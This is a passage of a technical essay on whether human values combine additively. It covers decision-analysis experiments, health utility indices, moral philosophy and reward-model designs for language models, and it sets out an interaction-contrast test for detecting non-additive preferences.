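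The bias cannot explain the results in the table above, because those nine pairs didn't use any amounts that participants had set. It is a bigger problem for analysts, who build utility functions from this kind of match, such as Keshavan Nair's certainty equivalent for retained earnings at Woodward-Clyde. Von Winterfeldt advised analysts to check such matches carefully against actual choices.

The experiment also gave a weak test of utility independence. Participants chose again between the sure gasoline and the gasoline gamble, now with some beef added to every outcome. With no beef, they valued the sure gasoline at $0.83 more than the gamble. With 5 pounds added the gap was $1.47, and with 10 pounds it was $1.53. The added beef seemed to make people more cautious, whereas the owner of the colour television in von Winterfeldt and Fischer's example became bolder. A similar trend appeared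 when the gamble was for beef and gasoline was added. Only the second trend was statistically significant, and von Winterfeldt did not reject utility independence.

### Choices without gambles

Additive models have done better in tests that use only sure outcomes. *A Model of Riskless Choice* (Adams and Fagot, 1956) describes an early design in which participants imagine hiring an executive. Each applicant has one of four levels of intelligence and one of four levels of ability to handle people, which makes 16 applicants and 120 possible pairs.

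An additive model makes predictions here that an analyst can check without measuring any utilities. Suppose an employer makes two choices:

1. High intelligence with middling people skills over middling intelligence with high people skills.
2. Middling intelligence with low people skills over low intelligence with middling people skills.

If the employer's values are additive, each choice gives an inequality between two sums. Adding the two inequalities cancels the middling levels and shows that the employer must prefer high intelligence with low people skills to low intelligence with high people skills. An employer who chooses the other way cannot have additive values.

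Most of the 120 pairs are less informative than this. In 84 of them, one applicant is at least as good as the other on both counts, so any sensible model predicts the choice. Only the other 36 require a trade-off.

Von Winterfeldt reviews four earlier experiments that also used gambles. In the first, Amos Tversky (1967) asked people to name selling prices for cigarettes and candy. A model that adds a value for each good described the prices of sure bundles very well. But the values that fitted the gambles differed consistently from those that fitted sure bundles, unless the probabilities in the model summed to something other than 1. This difference could count against expected utility, but von Winterfeldt points out that it could also arise if utility is additive for sure bundles and non-additive for gambles.

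The other three are closer to his own experiment:

- In 1971 von Winterfeldt asked people about apartments that differed in distance from campus and in access to transport. Their preferences among the apartments themselves were additive, but their preferences among gambles systematically violated additive independence.
- Gregory Fischer (1972) used gambles for used cars and found that the utilities departed significantly from a sum.
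- Delbeke and Fauville (1974) used holidays and jobs. They found some violations of additive independence even where preferences among sure options were additive, although they had too few participants to be conclusive.

These results are compatible, because preferences can be additive for sure outcomes but not for gambles, as in the health-and-wealth example. In several of these experiments, an additive model predicted people's overall preferences well, partly because a sum can closely approximate preferences that are not additive. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the attributes are independent.

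### Length and quality of life

Health economists have reason to test independence, because quality-adjusted life years represent someone's preferences between gambles only under certain conditions. One is that length of life is utility independent of health. Another is that the person would give up the same share of their remaining life for better health however long they have left. For example, someone who would give up 5 of 20 years would also give up 10 of 40.

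Researchers tested both conditions on 80 students at the Stockholm School of Economics and 92 at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The answers were consistent with the second condition, whether the researchers compared each student's own answers or compared groups of students. Utility independence had less support, although direct tests tend to favour it. Those tests hold the state of health constant across both gambles, which encourages people to ignore it, and anyone who ignores it will pass.

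Interactions also matter when health itself has several attributes. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) gives scoring formulas for a widely used index with eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, dexterity, emotion, cognition and pain. The formulas are based on surveys of the public's preferences, in which participants rated health states on a scale from 0 to 100 and also compared them with gambles.

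The index multiplies its attributes because a sum could not represent the interactions in people's answers. In an invented example, full health is worth 1, death is worth 0, and any one serious impairment reduces the value of life to 0.6. Adding the losses gives a value of 0.2 for two impairments, −0.2 for three and −2.2 for eight, which is far worse than death. Multiplying the values instead gives 0.36, 0.22 and about 0.02. An additive formula could avoid the extreme scores by making every loss smaller, but it would then understate how bad a single impairment is.

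In this example, the interaction contrast for sight and hearing is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.16, so they are complements. Restoring someone's hearing adds 0.4 if they can see and 0.24 if they cannot. Gasoline and beef gave the opposite sign, so attributes do not all interact in the same direction.

The multiplicative formula accurately predicts average scores for people whose answers researchers did not use to fit it, though individuals may differ from the average. Researchers usually score the EQ-5D, another common health questionnaire, additively, but some think this is less than ideal because its attributes also interact.

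### Do moral considerations add up?

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called the exceptions organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives the everyday example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, argued that a common kind of moral argument, the contrast argument, depends on the same assumption. Such an argument compares two cases that differ in only one factor, and concludes how much that factor matters in general. The best-known example comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Smith and Jones behaved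 equally badly, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

That conclusion follows if moral factors combine by addition. A factor in a sum contributes the same amount in every case, so if it contributes nothing in the bathroom case, it contributes nothing anywhere. Kagan objected that factors may combine in other ways, in which case a factor could make no difference in one case and a large difference in another.

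Self-defence is a plausible example. Many people think it is worse to push an innocent stranger into a pit than to fail to warn him about it. But if the stranger is about to kill you, pushing him and failing to warn him may both be permissible. A sum cannot produce both judgements, even if we rescale the total, because the difference between pushing and not warning would have to be zero in one case and more than zero in the other. So someone who holds both judgements has to give up one of them or give up additivity, and Rachels's argument leaves out the second option.

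A defender of additivity can reply by redefining the factors. "Killing someone who is not attacking you" could count as a single factor, separate from killing in self-defence. The factors can then still be added, but only because the interaction is now inside one of them, much as a generalized additive model lets attributes interact within a group. A contrast argument about one such factor then no longer supports any conclusion about the other.

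Brown questions whether additivity matters as much as philosophers have assumed. He argues that it matters only when both the whole and its parts could exist independently. The fact that an act is a killing can't exist apart from the act, so if Brown is right, it may make little sense to ask what that fact is worth by itself. But Kagan's worry still applies in a different form, because the self-defence example compares four complete acts and does not put a value on any isolated part.

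Other philosophers defend adding up reasons because it explains why considerations seem to pull in different directions when we deliberate. This is a weak argument for additivity in particular, since considerations could do this and also change each other's strength.

### Models of moral choices

Researchers have begun to fit models to people's moral choices, often using decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one such choice. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependants and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependants and has waited one year. Each would gain 25 years of life. A linear model predicts that people will choose the patient with the higher weighted sum of these features.

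Keswani and colleagues fitted linear models to the choices of simulated agents that did not choose linearly. Some agents' choices depended on combinations of features, and others followed a short decision tree. For the decision trees, even the best linear model made relatively many wrong predictions. Active learning, which picks each new question to be as informative as possible, did no better than random questions when the mismatch between model and agent was large. The simulations show how linear models can go wrong if people's moral preferences interact, but not whether real preferences do.

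Interviews hint that the value people place on one feature can depend on another. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) quote a participant who had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependant, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant reasoned that if the dependant was a child, living those 10 years could mean the patient left behind a young adult instead of a child. For this person, extra years of life seem to be worth more when someone depends on the patient, which would make the two features complements.

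The same participant expected to lose sleep over the decision. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in transcripts from 20 people, each of whom talked through three choices. Eighteen people showed hesitation, discomfort or something similar at least once, and eight did so in at least two of their three choices. A model fitted to forced choices cannot distinguish a hard decision like this from an easy one.

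Moral judgements outside medicine may depend on context in similar ways. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) asked people when someone may cut in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and kept the answers of 301 participants. For example, a customer who has dropped a soup spoon can probably go to the front for a new one, but one who wants to buy a soda probably can't.

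Awad and colleagues adapted a formalism built from conditional preferences to represent such judgements. An example of a conditional preference is preferring red wine to white if the meal is meat. An additive model cannot represent a preference that reverses when the condition changes. But they chose the formalism partly because it is graphical and intuitive, so their choice is not itself evidence that moral judgements interact.

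They also asked participants what would happen if people could always cut in line for the same reason. One more person cutting in to ask for a spoon hardly matters, but it might if everyone did it. People who answer this question are judging an act partly by what happens in other cases, which a model that scores each case separately would not account for.

### When one case depends on the others

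Some moral priorities apply only to a whole set of decisions. For example, someone might want an automated system for allocating kidneys to give a disadvantaged group its fair share. Whether a particular kidney should go to a member of the group then depends on who receives the others. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable and prove that pairwise comparisons can miss them entirely.

Their simplest example has two recipients, here called Ann and Ben, and two goods. A person who cares about equality scores an allocation 1 if each recipient gets one good and 0 if either gets both. The interaction contrast for the two decisions is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so the decisions are substitutes, meaning that giving Ann one good makes it less valuable to give her the other.

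Suppose a researcher asks who should get the first good and says nothing about the second. Equality favours Ann by 1 point if the second good will go to Ben, and Ben by 1 point if it will go to Ann. The two possibilities cancel, so the person's concern for equality doesn't affect the answer.

This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the person weights equality at 0.9 and helping family at 0.1, and Ann is family. Equality cancels out in both comparisons, so the person tends to choose Ann. A developer who fits a standard model to the answers will conclude that the person cares only about family and build a system that gives Ann everything. That scores 0.1 by the person's own values, while an allocation of one good each scores 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help, because the answers contain no information about the weight on equality.

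A priority that does not cancel completely can be misleading in another way. Suppose the person wants Ann to get 60% of the goods and Ben 40%, and judges an allocation by the squared gaps between the actual and ideal shares:

| Allocation | Score |
|---|---|
| One good each | −(0.1² + 0.1²) = −0.02 |
| Both to Ann | −(0.4² + 0.4²) = −0.32 |
| Both to Ben | −(0.6² + 0.6²) = −0.72 |

If the other good goes to Ben, giving this one to Ann improves the score by 0.70. If the other good goes to Ann, giving her this one as well lowers the score by 0.30. A person who averages over the two possibilities favours Ann by 0.20 for each good. The developer sees consistent answers in favour of Ann and gives her both goods, although the person would much prefer that Ann and Ben get one each.

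Decisions can also be complements across cases. Equal treatment requires a system to make the same decision about two people who differ only in a trait such as ethnic group. If matching decisions score 1 and different ones score 0, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Flanigan and Si show that the priority on equal treatment can also be missing from pairwise comparisons.

The Bradley-Terry model rules out all of these priorities. Flanigan and Si prove that it corresponds to a special case of their model, in which people apply every priority to each case separately and are never indifferent or torn between options. Voting theorists have long recognised a similar problem in committee elections, where a voter may want one candidate only if certain others also win.

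Their results depend on how people answer when they don't know what will happen in the other cases. The cancellation occurs if people weigh equally every way the system might behave in those cases. Someone who imagines a specific background, such as Ann having received nothing so far, would answer differently, and researchers would need experiments to find out which of these people do. If a comparison leaves out the background, researchers can't tell from the answer what the person assumed about it.

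Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly what their priorities are and using the answers to interpret the comparisons. They developed their argument mainly for simple allocation decisions, but it also covers language models if each prompt counts as a case. For example, an annotator may be unable to tell whether a harsh answer about one political party is fair without seeing how the model answers the same question about its rival.

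## Which reward models assume that values add up, and how can one check?

Whether a reward model can represent values that interact depends on how it computes its score. A neural network that reads the whole answer can learn almost any interaction, while a weighted sum of separate scores leaves no room for one. Four designs are common:

| Design | How it computes the reward | Can two attributes interact? |
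|---|---|---|
| One network fitted to comparisons | The network outputs a single number for the whole answer | Yes, in any way the network learns |
| One score per attribute | A weighted sum of the scores, with weights that are fixed or depend on the prompt | Not in the sum, though one score may reflect several qualities |
| Hand-chosen features | A weighted sum of measured quantities | Only if someone adds a feature for the combination |
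| Rubric | A weighted sum of verdicts on written criteria | Only if a single criterion covers both |

### One network, one number

In a popular version of the first design, a language model converts the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers called features. A final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Because that layer is linear, theorists sometimes treat reward learning as a linear problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, for example, calls its approach to combining annotators' preferences "linear social choice".

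A linear final layer does not make the reward additive in human values, because the features need not correspond to separate values. Suppose one feature equals 1 when an answer is accurate, another equals 1 when it is clear, and a third equals 1 only when it is both. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 1.2, the rewards are:

| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate | 0.3 | 0 |

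The reward is a weighted sum of features, but accuracy adds 1.7 to the reward for a clear answer and only 0.5 for an unclear one. This interaction between accuracy and clarity comes entirely from the third feature. Real networks learn thousands of unnamed features, so a developer can't tell from the weights whether two qualities interact.

This design does assume that one number can rank all the answers to a prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a small example where that is impossible. Annotators as a group prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each by two to one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one preference requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The gaps from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1 would therefore have to add up to about 2.08. For any three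 numbers, these gaps add up to zero, so no network, however large, can fit these preferences.

Loops like this don't show whether annotators' values are additive. Three annotators who rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 produce these majorities even if each of them has additive values.

Richer features can make such conflicts worse. A network that cannot distinguish answer 1 from answer 3 must give them the same reward, so it misses a real preference but also hides the loop. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, Dong and colleagues found that total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. So the capacity that lets a network represent interactions can also increase total error when annotators disagree.

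Some developers write interactions into the model explicitly. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, add four measured quantities to a network's features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar it is to the prompt. They also include terms that multiply these quantities by the network's features. Text-only models scored below 0.74 at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, and the best extended model reached 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Oprea and Bâra conclude that interactions influence preference learning. But the full model adds both the quantities and the interaction terms, so its gain over a text-only model could come from either.

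### One score per attribute

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model that scores an answer on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network reads only the prompt and chooses the weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. The reward is

R = g₁(x)r₁ + g₂(x)r₂ + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉

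where x is the prompt, the r's are the attribute scores and the g's are the weights. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer, and much less when someone asks for help with mathematics.

Prompt-dependent weights allow each attribute to interact with the prompt, but for any single prompt the model is still a weighted sum of its scores. For the bicarbonate question, it can give correctness more weight in every answer, but it cannot make citing the patient's blood values worth less in answers that recommend an overdose than in other answers, unless one of the 19 scores already reflects that combination. In the language of generalized additive models, each group contains the prompt and only one attribute of the answer.

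The model also corrects for length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple that brought the adjusted score's correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. The result is still a weighted sum of the original scores.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two answers higher, the model scored 89.0. A Bradley-Terry model built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 83.6. The two differed in training data as well as design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the changing weights helped.

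Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, keep the weights fixed. Their model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and adds up the weighted scores. The weights come from the entropy of each rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values. Li and colleagues found that rules with higher entropy were worse at picking out the answer that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96 on one dataset and −0.84 on another. They therefore set

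wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/2) / (e^(−H₁/2) + … + e^(−H₁₀/2))

where Hₖ is the entropy of rule k. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 2, their weights would be 0.68 and 0.32.

These weights measure how informative the ratings on each rule are, not how much the rule matters. A rule on which every answer got the same rating would have zero entropy and the largest possible weight, even though it could never affect a comparison. The weights also don't limit how far high ratings on some rules can make up for a low rating on another. If all ten weights are equal, an answer that satisfies nine rules perfectly but completely violates the privacy rule scores 0.90, while an answer rated 0.85 on every rule scores 0.85.

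Models of this kind are additive in their own scores, but not necessarily in the qualities of the text. A network that produces a "helpfulness" score reads the whole answer, so clarity may raise the score less when the facts are wrong. The helpfulness score then contains an interaction between clarity and accuracy, much as the single moral factor "killing someone who is not attacking you" contains an interaction between killing and whether the victim is an attacker.

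### Features that someone chose

Developers often write the reward by hand in robotics and other applications where they can measure outcomes directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for non-experts in reinforcement learning. For a driving task, a designer starts with objectives such as avoiding traffic and driving smoothly, asks why each one matters, and arrives at more basic objectives such as saving time and avoiding discomfort. The designer then chooses a measurement for each, such as trip duration or peak acceleration. The reward is a weighted sum of these measurements.

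Shi and Knox justify the sum with the reasons that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 in an influential paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. The argument is that linear rewards keep the computation feasible, are generally sufficient, cover a representative subset of states, and allow a designer to relax a strict constraint into a penalty. Any nonlinearity can go into the features. Shi and Knox add that linear rewards are easier to interpret and that their own method of fitting the weights only makes sense for linear rewards.

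Most of these reasons concern convenience. Only the claim that linear rewards are generally sufficient is about whether they fit what people want, and whether it is true depends on the choice of features. If a passenger minds jerky driving more on long trips, the designer can add the product of duration and peak acceleration as another feature. The reward is then still linear in its features but represents the interaction. However, the designer has to think of that feature first, whereas a network might learn the interaction from comparisons.

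Shi and Knox fit the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary trips. Each answer rules out a large share of the remaining possible weights, so a few questions per feature can be enough. They consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, because they only ask questions that earlier answers have left open.

The drawback of this advantage, which Shi and Knox do not discuss, is that the procedure can't detect when a person's values are not additive, because some set of weights always fits the answers it collects. To check, a designer has to ask a question whose answer the model already implies. In a linear reward, only the differences between two trips matter, so a passenger who would pay $5 extra to arrive ten minutes sooner in a jerky car should also pay it in a smooth one. If the passenger refuses in the smooth car, no weights on time, money and smoothness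 can fit both choices.

### Rubrics

The standard rubric reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents it, is

R = clip[ (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights) ]

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge model marks criterion i as met and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Clipping replaces any negative result with 0. In the bicarbonate rubric, the positive weights sum to 22, so the answer with the overdose and the safe answer each receive 9/22, or about 0.41.

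Clipping negative totals to zero creates a small exception to additivity. If an answer's penalties outweigh its points by 5, meeting another criterion worth 3 doesn't raise its score. Above zero, each criterion is worth the same amount in every answer.

Rubrics can also be additive without being linear, if the judge gives partial marks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. If meeting one criterion raises its mark from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another raises its mark only from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much even though the rubric weights them equally. The paper proposes applying a curve to each mark before adding them up. This changes how much each criterion contributes, but each contribution still doesn't depend on the other criteria.

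Other rubric rewards allow interactions. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark some criteria as prerequisites for others. A dependent criterion keeps 20% of its value if the answer fails a strong prerequisite and 60% if it fails a weak one. A third kind of link switches a criterion off when it doesn't apply. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice.

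Suppose the right dose is worth 5 points and citing the patient's values is worth 3, but the right dose is a strong prerequisite for citing the values. Citing them would then earn 3 points with the right dose and 0.6 with a wrong one. The interaction contrast would be 8 − 5 − 0.6 + 0 = 2.4. It would be zero if the points simply added up.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It computes a weighted sum, then sets the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. If the answer partly meets one essential criterion and fully meets the rest, the reward drops by a few points.

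Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole checklist and asking for one overall score. The judge model then combines the items itself, so the formula is as hidden as a neural network's.

### Testing a trained model

When the formula is hidden, a developer can find out how two attributes combine by experiment:

1. Choose a prompt and two attributes that a writer can change separately, such as accuracy and clarity.
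2. Write four versions of an answer, with both attributes, only one, only the other, and neither.
3. Score each version with the reward model.
4. Calculate the interaction contrast.

If the model gives the rewards in the table above, the contrast is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.2. This is the difference between the 1.5 that clarity adds to the reward for an accurate answer and the 0.3 it adds for an inaccurate one. One prompt is weak evidence, so the developer repeats the test on many prompts. The developer should look at the spread of the contrasts as well as their average, because they could average to zero if the attributes are complements for some prompts and substitutes for others.

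Changing one attribute and nothing else is hard. A clearer answer is often longer, and the reward model may respond to the length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite answers one attribute at a time, and relies on approximate edits because perfect ones are not possible. One precaution is to have the same writer or language model produce all four versions, so that any trace of its style appears in each. Another is to measure how much the reward changes when only the wording does. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which made single edits to medical answers, paraphrasing alone moved the reward by about one point.

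The test is also useful for rubrics and other weighted sums. The formula guarantees a contrast of zero only if the judge's verdict on each criterion does not depend on the rest of the answer. A judge model might accept a vague explanation when the dose is right but reject the same explanation when the dose is wrong. The judge and rubric together would then have an interaction that is not in the formula.

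### Size and sign

The size of the contrast depends on the reward's scale. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, the contrast rises from 1.2 to 12, although the model still ranks all answers and gambles the same way. To compare models, one can divide the contrast by the gap between the best and worst versions. Here the result is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, so 60% of the total improvement depends on having both attributes together.

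Dividing does not help if the two scales differ nonlinearly. Suppose a nonlinear rescaling leaves 0, 0.3 and 0.5 unchanged but lowers 2.0 to 0.8. The four versions keep their order, but the contrast falls from 1.2 to 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0 = 0. So, as with health and wealth, a contrast of 1.2 doesn't show that the ranking is non-additive. It does affect training, though, because training averages the rewards.

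A reversal in sign is stronger evidence. Suppose the attributes are the right dose and a confident tone:

| | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong dose | −0.3 | 0 |

A confident tone raises the reward when the dose is right and lowers it when the dose is wrong. Rescaling the reward with any increasing function cannot remove this reversal, so no additive model can reproduce the ranking. Decision analysts would say that tone is not preferentially independent of the dose.

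A ranking without reversals may still not be additive, because the trade-off between two attributes may depend on a third, as in von Winterfeldt and Fischer's ranking of farms and flats. To check for this, a developer can take two answers, one more accurate and the other clearer, and score polite versions of both, then rude versions of both. If the order changes, the ranking is not additive.

### What comparisons can identify

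A test on a reward model shows what the model rewards, which may differ from what people value. Annotators can take the same test by comparing the four versions in pairs. Bradley-Terry determines only the differences between rewards, but these are enough to compute the contrast, which adds two rewards and subtracts two.

Only two of the possible comparisons are necessary to test whether the values are additive. With the rewards in the accuracy and clarity example, annotators would choose the clear answer over the unclear one 82% of the time when both are accurate, and 57% of the time when both are inaccurate. The log-odds are 1.5 and 0.3, which differ by the contrast of 1.2. If the values were additive, the two percentages would be equal. With 100 independent choices for each comparison, the 95% margin of error for the difference in log-odds is about ±0.64, which is small enough to detect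 an interaction of this size but not a much smaller one.

This calculation assumes that annotators' choices reflect the true gap in quality between two answers. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) argues that choices can be near 50-50 either because the answers are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that annotators rarely notice. Xing models this by multiplying the true gap between two answers by an attention factor. If the factor is the same for every comparison, it only rescales the rewards, so a contrast of zero stays at zero.

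Uneven attention from annotators can make two independent qualities appear to interact. Suppose accuracy and clarity each add 1 to an answer's worth, whether or not the other is present. Annotators respond to the full difference in one quality when both answers have the other, but to only 30% of it when both lack the other, perhaps because they skim bad answers. In these comparisons, they choose as if an answer with both qualities were worth 1.3, an answer with only one were worth 0.3, and an answer with neither were worth 0. The contrast appears to be 0.7, although it is really zero. Those choices look consistent, so collecting more of them would not reveal the mistake. Xing proves more generally that comparison choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and annotators' default tendencies.

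Uneven attention sometimes has a detectable effect on comparisons. Xing shows that a single reward can fit a set of comparisons exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models, fail this check by more than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention could be the cause, but so could the kind of disagreement between annotators that Dong and colleagues describe.

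Fitting a Bradley-Terry model anyway can give the wrong ranking. In one of Xing's examples, which has three answers, the better answer in each pair wins a majority. The fitted reward still ranks the second-best answer first, because annotators see its advantage over the worst answer unusually clearly.

A more basic problem arises when two attributes always occur together in the training data. If every accurate answer is also clear, and every inaccurate one unclear, the comparisons only determine the gap between having both and having neither. Suppose that gap is 2.0. All of these rewards fit the data equally well:

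| Accurate only | Clear only | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.7 | −1.5 |

The trained model will still score an accurate but unclear answer, and the four-version test will still produce a contrast. But that contrast depends on how the network extrapolates, because no annotator judged such an answer. The comparisons cannot determine the contrast if even one of the four combinations is missing. Rewritten answers could supply the missing combinations, provided that people judge them.

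### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have computed this two-attribute contrast on a trained reward model. The closest work changes one attribute at a time.

*RATE* (2024) estimates how much a reward model's score changes, on average, when an answer gains one attribute and nothing else changes. It rewrites answers because comparing existing ones would mix up attributes that tend to occur together, such as helpfulness and length. But an average effect can hide an interaction. If the four combinations in the accuracy and clarity example are equally common, clarity's average effect is 0.9, halfway between 1.5 and 0.3, and a model in which clarity always adds 0.9 would give the same result.

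*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for specific patterns in how a reward model scores answers instead of starting from a fixed list of attributes. It proposes a feature to explain why one answer scored higher than another, then checks that adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. This check does not vary a second feature at the same time. Either method could be extended to pairs of attributes by making both edits to the same answer.

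More evidence is available on language models that make choices or act as judges. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulates jurors with language models and fits a regression that includes interactions between three factors: emotional appeal, remorse, and how well the defendant matches the juror's sympathies. The coefficient on the product of all three is positive, which the paper interprets as the factors reinforcing one another. That coefficient alone doesn't show this, because the interactions between pairs of factors could be negative and outweigh it.

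Other researchers have fitted additive models and measured how well they predict choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models to choose between pairs of drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and every pair required a trade-off. A weighted sum of the differences in ratings predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, and accuracy for individual models and topics ranged from about 65% to 89%.

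Interactions could explain the remaining errors, but so could inconsistency, since the models sometimes chose differently when given the same problem again. The weighted sum also treated the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, so a curved but additive function might do better.

Asking the models directly cannot replace a test, because the attribute they named as most important matched the one found from the fitted weights only 61% of the time.

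In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. A weighted sum of the attribute judgements predicted the judges' overall verdicts about 82% of the time. Cao and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the judges combine attributes linearly.

Cao and colleagues then tried two ways to make four of the judges agree better with reference labels, most of which came from people. One method changed only the weights on the attributes, and the other retrained the judge. With all the training data, retraining did better for three of the four judges, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They suggest that a single set of weights may miss interactions or priorities that change with the question. But retraining can also change how a judge assesses each attribute, so the difference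 does not measure interaction.

Missing attributes are another possible reason why weighted sums fall short. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied human judgements of writing, code, mathematics and other creative work. They gave the scores on their written criteria to a neural network, which could combine them in any way, including through interactions. A model that also read the text still predicted people's preferences better in all seven fields, so an assumption of additivity can't explain the gap.

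*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested directly for interactions in people's preferences. It predicted when people would want help from an AI system, using four yes-or-no features of the task, including how urgent it was and how much effort it took. The features alone gave 59.7% accuracy, and adding all six pairwise interactions gave 59.5%. Always guessing the more common choice would have given 55.2%, so even the features alone explained little.

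Predictive accuracy can also miss interactions. In the accuracy and clarity example, annotators prefer the clear answer 82% of the time in one comparison and 57% in the other. A model without the interaction could predict the same winner both times and lose no predictive accuracy, even though clarity is worth five times as much in an accurate answer as in an inaccurate one.

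## Why can an additive model predict choices well and fail when it is optimised?

In the early 1970s, several researchers tested additive models by comparing weighted sums of attribute ratings with people's overall judgements of the same options. Von Winterfeldt reports that the correlations were usually in the .80s and often in the .90s, where 1 is a perfect fit. Yet his participants' judgements of gambles clearly violated additive independence. The difference between gambles and sure outcomes explains part of this mismatch, but a weighted sum can also fit judgements of sure outcomes very well when those judgements are not additive.

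### Why sums fit so well

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave the standard explanation in *Linear models in decision making* (1974). An additive model predicts non-additive preferences well if people's judgements contain error and if more of each attribute is always better, whatever the levels of the others. Psychologists call the second condition conditional monotonicity. When it holds, any sensible rule gives high scores to options that are good in every respect and low scores to options that are bad in every respect. An additive model does the same, so it can go wrong only on options that are good in some respects and bad in others.

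Dawes (1972) showed in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that error in measuring the attributes also favours additive models. Suppose a job requires a minimum of numeracy and a minimum of literacy. With perfect tests, suitable candidates fill a rectangle on a graph of the two scores, and no straight line separates them from the rest. With unreliable tests, a candidate who barely passes both is less likely to be suitable than one who barely passes one and excels at the other, because either of the first candidate's true scores could be below the minimum. The best boundary is therefore a curve, and as the error grows it approaches the straight line that a weighted sum produces.

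An additive model can predict non-additive values well even when the data contain no error. In a 1961 experiment that Dawes discusses, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson assigned values to drawings of ellipses using the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and greyness, so every term multiplied two attributes. Participants who learned from feedback gave estimates that correlated .84 with the true values, while an equally weighted sum of the three attributes correlated .97. Dawes concluded that linear models are very useful for prediction but poor evidence of how people judge, because they are "too easily fit by the data".

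An additive model can even fit better than a model of the correct form. *The Devil Rides Again* (Birnbaum, 1973) presents an invented table of ratings in which two test scores combine by multiplication, without error. A linear model correlated .930 with the ratings, while a multiplicative model correlated only .899 because the usual way of fitting it put the zero points of the scales in the wrong places. In the table, raising one score increased the rating when the other score was low and decreased it when the other was high. No additive model can reproduce that reversal, but missing it barely lowered the linear model's correlation.

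Similar results come from people's real choices. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, studied how people choose apartments. Contrary to their expectation, a model in which an apartment's strengths can make up for its weaknesses did not predict less accurately when people used rules that did not allow this, such as rejecting any apartment above a certain rent.

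### A product that looks like a sum

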